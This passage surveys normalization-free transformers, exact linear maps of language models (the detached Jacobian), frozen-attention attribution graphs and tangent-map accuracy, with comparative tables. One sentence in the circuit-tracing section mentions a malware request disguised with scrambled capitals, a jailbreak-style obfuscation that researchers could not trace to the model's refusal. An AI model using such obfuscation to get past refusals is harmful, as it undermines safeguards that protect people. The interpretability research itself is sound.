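In large models, some limit on extreme values seems necessary. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, plotted LayerNorm's outputs against its inputs in trained models. For a single token the points lie on a straight line, as they must, since σ is one number per token. But tokens with extreme values have a larger σ and a flatter line, so in deeper layers all the points together form an S-shaped curve. About 99% of them lie on its nearly straight middle part. Zhu and colleagues therefore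 replaced normalization with Dynamic Tanh (DyT),

DyT(x) = γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β

where α is a single learned number. Training Llama models on 200 billion tokens gave losses of 1.60 with DyT and 1.59 with RMSNorm at 7 billion parameters, and 1.45 with both at 70 billion.

*SCALAR* (2025), an interpretability study, adopted DyT because it acts on each entry separately, which makes the derivative of an MLP block easier to compute. But tanh is analytic, so DyT only replaces one smooth function with another. It also lacks the property that the forum argument relies on. Doubling x changes tanh(αx), so vectors in the same direction no longer give the same MLP input.

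In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025), Chen, Lu and colleagues searched for better curves and chose Derf, which uses the error function, a rescaled version of GELU's gate Φ. In GPT-2 Small, the loss was 2.94 with LayerNorm, 2.97 with DyT and 2.94 with Derf. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives DyT from RMSNorm and proposes a third curve, smooth like the other two, that treats outliers more like normalization does.

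A piecewise linear option does exist. Clipping each entry, so that it passes unchanged between −1 and 1 and stays at the limit beyond them, adds only flat boundaries, two for each entry. Both papers tried it in ViT-Base, an image classifier:

| In place of LayerNorm | Piecewise linear? | ImageNet accuracy, Zhu and colleagues | ImageNet accuracy, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm kept | no | 82.3% | 82.3% |
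| Scaling only | yes | training failed | training failed |
| Clipped linear | yes | 82.2% | 82.3% |
| tanh | no | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| Error function | no | not tested | 82.8% |

Clipping does almost no harm here, which suggests that the limit on large values matters and the smoothness of the curve does not. The next step would be to test a language model with clipped linear layers. Somani tried a different piecewise linear substitute, BandNorm, which limits the total size of a vector's positive and negative entries. In a model the size of GPT-2 Small, BandNorm raised the loss from 3.134 to 3.318, a far larger increase than removing LayerNorm after training caused.

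Later tests of the smooth replacements in language models are less encouraging. With 64 million parameters and 118 million training tokens, *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) measured a loss of 4.313 with DyT, 3.631 with LayerNorm and 3.635 with RMSNorm. DyT did better only with 1 million tokens, where the other models memorized the data. The test may understate DyT's performance because it started α at 2, while Zhu and colleagues had found that language models need careful tuning of α and that 1 or less worked best.

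*Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (2026) trained billion-parameter models and found that Derf's loss was 0.97 higher than RMSNorm's with the optimizer Muon. The gap was about a third as large with the more common AdamW. Tuning α addressed the gap under Muon. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) criticizes DyT for not controlling how activations grow with depth, and proposes another tanh-based layer that does.

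## Writing a whole language model as a linear map at one input

Removing LayerNorm or replacing softmax changes the model. An alternative is to keep the model intact and fix its nonlinear factors at the values they take for one input, which makes everything else linear. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, did this for whole language models with up to 70 billion parameters. The resulting matrices reproduce each model's output up to rounding error. This match follows from algebra and would also hold for a model with random weights, so the match alone does not make the matrices useful.

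### The derivative times the input

The method starts from a property of ReLU networks without biases. Multiplying the input by a positive number c leaves every neuron's on/off state unchanged, so it also multiplies the output by c:

f(cx) = c·f(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives

J(x) x = f(x)

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives at x. The derivative reproduces the output with no offset. Arcadia Science (2025) credits this observation to an earlier paper on the "extended data Jacobian matrix", and later researchers used it to study networks that remove noise from images.

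The identity fails when the network has biases. In the two-neuron ReLU example, the derivative at (2, 0.5) is (−1, −2). Multiplying it by the input gives −3, but the output is −1. The difference of 2 is the offset, which comes from the second neuron's bias. Without that bias, the pre-activations are x1 and x1 + x2, and the product and the output are both −3.

Smooth activations break it too, and so does normalization, whose derivative sends the input to zero. The table shows the two-neuron network without its bias, at the same input:

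| Network | Output | Derivative times input | Frozen map times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | −3.000 | −3.000 | −3.000 |
| SiLU | −2.859 | −3.315 | −2.859 |
| RMSNorm, then SiLU | −1.812 | 0 | −1.812 |

In a whole transformer, the derivative times the input is generally nonzero, because the residual stream carries the unnormalized token vectors past each block. But this product doesn't equal the output.

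### What to freeze

Golden's method relies on the fact that every nonlinear step in these models has the form A(x)x, a matrix that depends on the input times the input itself. Freezing A(x) leaves a linear step:

| Part of the model | Formula | Frozen | Left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | γ ⊙ x/r | r | x |
| Attention | Σ_j α_j W_V x_j | the weights α_j | the token vectors x_j |
| Plain GELU or SiLU neuron | a·g(a) | the gate g(a) | a |
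| SwiGLU neuron | SiLU(a)·u | the whole gate branch | u |

In the last row, freezing only the sigmoid is not enough, because the derivative times the input would then be twice the output.

In software, this takes only a few changes. The program computes each frozen factor as usual but treats it as a constant when it differentiates. Golden calls the result the detached Jacobian. It consists of one matrix J_i for each input token, and the model's final vector is

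y = Σ_i J_i x_i

where x_i is the embedding of token i, the vector that enters the first block. Each matrix multiplies only one token's embedding but depends on the whole sequence, so one has to recompute all of them for every new prompt. For an eight-token prompt in Llama 3.2 3B, this takes about ten seconds. The models must also have no biases, or the formula needs an offset.

### Results on open models

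Golden tested Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2, mostly with the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". The largest model was a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B. The relative error was about 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic and 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit. The paper's final version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), reports less than 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic, for models up to Qwen 3 14B. The error shrinks as precision increases, which is consistent with rounding being its only source. Using the ordinary derivative instead gave results far from the model's output.

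Golden then applied a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple terms. Each term takes the input's component along one direction, scales it by a singular value and outputs the result along another direction. For most matrices, a few terms were far larger than the rest. Golden measured this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. Over 100 short phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. A stable rank of 1.01 means that the squares of all the other singular values add up to 1% of the square of the largest.

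The directions often correspond to recognizable words. In Llama 3.2 3B, which continues the bridge prompt with "most", the output directions include "most" and "first", and the input directions include "bridge", "Marin" and words with no clear connection to the prompt. In Qwen 3 14B, the words are unintelligible in early layers. By layer 25 they include "bridge", "highway" and "exit", and the predicted word, "only", becomes prominent later. Some intermediate layers also give "Saddam", "Mosul" and "Kuwait", which are harder to explain. For the phrase "The broken", the second direction in Qwen 3 4B gives Chinese words for a bicycle, a vase, a necklace and a window, all of which can break.

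### Whether the map is local

The title changed between versions because "locally linear" was misleading. According to both versions, the map reproduces the output only at the input where it was computed, not at nearby inputs. The final version uses the term "pointwise linear" and states that the model is not piecewise linear, so the map does not come from a linear region.

Golden adds that a short distance away, the detached Jacobian would be "extremely different". That can't hold at very short distances, because the gates, attention weights and normalization factors all change continuously. The more basic problem is that the frozen map gets the effect of even a tiny change wrong. In the small network with RMSNorm and SiLU, the frozen map has coefficients of −0.616 and −1.163, and the tangent map has 0.300 and −1.200. Increasing x1 from 2 gives:

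| Increase in x1 | True change in output | Tangent map | Frozen map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.210 | +0.300 | −0.616 |
| 0.1 | +0.029 | +0.030 | −0.062 |
| 0.01 | +0.0030 | +0.0030 | −0.0062 |

A local approximation's relative error should shrink as the change in the input shrinks, and the tangent map's does. The frozen map predicts a change in the wrong direction at every step size because it ignores how the gates and r change.

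Golden argues that the neighbourhood matters less for language models, since their inputs are always the embeddings of actual tokens. This is fair for the first layer, but researchers who study a model's internals usually edit vectors in the middle of the network, where any small change is possible. Swapping one token for another is also a large change.

### Many maps with the same output

Any function has a factorization of the form A(x)x, except at inputs where x is zero and the output is not. For a single vector x with output y, one choice is

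A = y xᵀ / ‖x‖²

because xᵀx = ‖x‖². For a sequence, the matrices y x_iᵀ / Σ_j ‖x_j‖² work in the same way. They reproduce the output exactly without using anything about the model except its output.

This trivial map would also do well on some of Golden's other measures. Its stable rank is exactly 1. Its output direction is y itself, which decodes to the model's most likely next words, and its input direction for each token is that token's own embedding. So low rank and relevant words are not enough to show that a map describes the computation. Golden's map does contain more, including the second and third directions and the changes from layer to layer, and it comes from the model's weights.

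Many other maps give the same output, because adding any matrix that sends the current input to zero leaves the output unchanged. For eight tokens in Llama 3.2 3B, the matrices have about 75 million entries, and matching the output imposes only 3,072 equations on them. In the small network, x1 contributes −1.231 and x2 contributes −0.581 under the frozen map, compared with −1.706 and −0.107 under the trivial map. Both pairs add up to −1.812 within rounding.

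A given network has a unique tangent map, but the model's behaviour on real text doesn't determine it. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, point out that real activations fill only a small part of the available space. A derivative also depends on how the network would behave just outside that part, and this behaviour can change without affecting any output on real activations. They demonstrated this by training a small adapter that changed what an average of the derivatives seemed to show but left the model's outputs the same.

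Averaging over many inputs doesn't give a single linear map either. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) compared a layer's average derivative with the linear map that best predicts the layer's output. The two agree exactly if the inputs are normally distributed. Their cosine similarity was 0.98 on artificial inputs with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, but only 0.44 on the real inputs.

### Testing maps with interventions

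A better test of a map is to change something inside the model and check whether the map predicts the effect. Golden tried a version of this in a pilot experiment. Golden took the matrices for "The Golden Gate" from an intermediate layer, applied them to the embeddings of a new phrase, and mixed the result into that layer's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco".

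Golden regards this as validation that the map captures real semantic content. But the published table has only one example for each of three models. Also, when one term dominates a matrix, its output points in nearly the same direction whatever vector it multiplies. The procedure may therefore amount to adding a fixed "Golden Gate Bridge" vector, a standard technique that needs no linear map of the model, and the trivial map might well have worked too.

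Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, ran a much more informative test. They used sentences such as "After Ann and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", which the model should complete with "Ann". Activation patching replaces one component's activation with its value from a prompt in which the names have swapped roles, and measures how the scores of the two names change. Running this for every component is expensive, so researchers often estimate the effects from the derivative. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues instead froze the normalization factors and the gates of the activation functions, but not the attention weights. The table gives the correlation between the estimated and the measured effects over 100 pairs of prompts:

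| Model | MLP outputs, derivative | MLP outputs, partly frozen | Residual stream, derivative | Residual stream, partly frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.230 | 0.549 |

The frozen map does better here because patching replaces a whole activation, which is a large change, and the tangent map's advantage holds only for small ones. These results are good evidence that freezing can be informative, though they come from one simple task, and a correlation would stay high even if every estimate were double the true value. The fit was also much worse for Qwen2-7B, the largest model. For attention outputs, the derivative was already good in most models, and in GPT-2 Small it was slightly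 better than the partly frozen map (0.979 against 0.962).

The comparison changes normalization and GELU together, so it can't show which of them matters more. But derivative-based estimates were barely better in models without LayerNorm, so freezing GELU may account for much of the gain.

Studies also differ in what they freeze. In a gated layer, Golden freezes the gate branch and attributes everything to the value branch, while Rezaei Jafari and colleagues divide the credit equally between the two. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses their method but freezes the attention weights as well. The best choice may depend on the intervention, and finding it requires a comparison like the one above.

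### Freezing in circuit analysis

Circuit analysis, which tries to identify the steps a model uses for a particular task, has relied on frozen attention since at least 2021. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trace the approach to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), where Elhage and colleagues split each attention head into a part that decides where to attend and a part that decides what to copy. The second part is linear when the attention pattern is fixed. They mainly studied small models with attention layers but no MLPs, in which fixing the attention patterns leaves a sum of linear paths from each input token to the output. They studied separately how the attention patterns form.

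Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the approach to complete models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku. Freezing attention and normalization leaves the MLPs nonlinear, so the team trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network of up to 30 million sparse features, to imitate the MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, is active only above a threshold, and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

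For a given prompt, they draw an attribution graph with the active features as nodes. The strength of a connection from feature s to feature t is

A_(s→t) = a_s · w_(s→t)

where a_s is how active s is and w_(s→t) is the weight between them through all the frozen linear paths. A feature's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming connections. When a smaller, 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", for example, the graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and from there to "DAG".

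Again, the model underlying the graph reproduces the original's output exactly because it is built to. The transcoder doesn't imitate the MLPs perfectly (its normalized error was 21.7% in Haiku), so Ameisen and colleagues add the difference back as constant "error nodes". Without this correction, and with attention running normally, the 18-layer model with their largest transcoder matched the original's top prediction on about half of a set of test prompts. They say that an exact match doesn't guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms.

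They also acknowledge that, because parts of the model are frozen, the graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. In many cases, they write, this makes the graphs "essentially useless". For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show the interesting part, that a head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph doesn't show how the model recognized 1945 as the right answer.

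The error nodes hide other steps. When a request for malware was written with scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when the output depends on their suppression.

Later work tries to explain the attention patterns themselves. An attention score is a product of a query and a key, so it can be written as a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add such explanations to attribution graphs. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace why each head attends where it does on a given prompt, without training a replacement for the MLPs.

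### Agreement with interventions

Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by switching off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is good evidence that the graphs identify which features matter to which others, but the correlation ignores whether an influence is positive or negative. Some agreement is also built in, because direct connections are almost certain to show the predicted effect when attention stays frozen during the test. The test is therefore mainly a check on whether the graphs predict indirect effects correctly.

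A stricter test compared the full response of the two models to a small disturbance. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. With a similarity of 0.8, the error would be 0.36 even if the predicted change had the best possible length, so most of this error is in the direction. The errors grew substantially over further layers, especially in the size of the change. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this growth comes from the frozen normalization factors, which can't shrink a change when the residual stream grows. They froze attention in the original model too, so these figures don't include error from holding the attention patterns fixed.

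### How far a tangent map stays accurate

More recent work measures tangent maps, mostly across a single layer. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) used them to study how each layer responds to the previous layer's contribution. In five of seven model families, a layer partly reverses that contribution. In the tangent maps, they found some directions that the next layer cancels one for one, and a smaller set that it reinforces. When they changed the size of the previous layer's contribution, the strength of the correction varied approximately linearly with it. This fits a linear description, but a single measure of strength can't show how accurate the whole map is.

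Some studies also find that tangent maps are similar across inputs. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) computed them for different prompts in Gemma 2 2B. At each layer, a few directions dominated, and the singular values had similar profiles across prompts. The paper uses the maps to plan how to steer the model, and in ten test runs the tracking error stayed within its theoretical bound. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) fitted much smaller linear models to how a disturbance travels through the layers. These linear models matched the effects of real interventions better in larger language models.

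A tangent map can be misleading over many layers. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) studies activation plateaus, in which a small change to an early layer has little effect near the end of the model. A tangent map computed on a plateau would predict a small effect for larger changes too, and would miss the point where the output starts to change quickly. This could be one reason derivatives poorly predict the effect of swapping whole activations.

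Provable bounds on the tangent map's error are still far too loose to be useful. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to extend findings about one input to a small neighbourhood, which requires such a bound. In a four-layer synthetic transformer, the provable bound was at least 75 times larger than the error estimated from random samples, even with a 50% safety margin added to the estimate. The paper uses the sampled estimate in practice, though random samples can miss the worst case.
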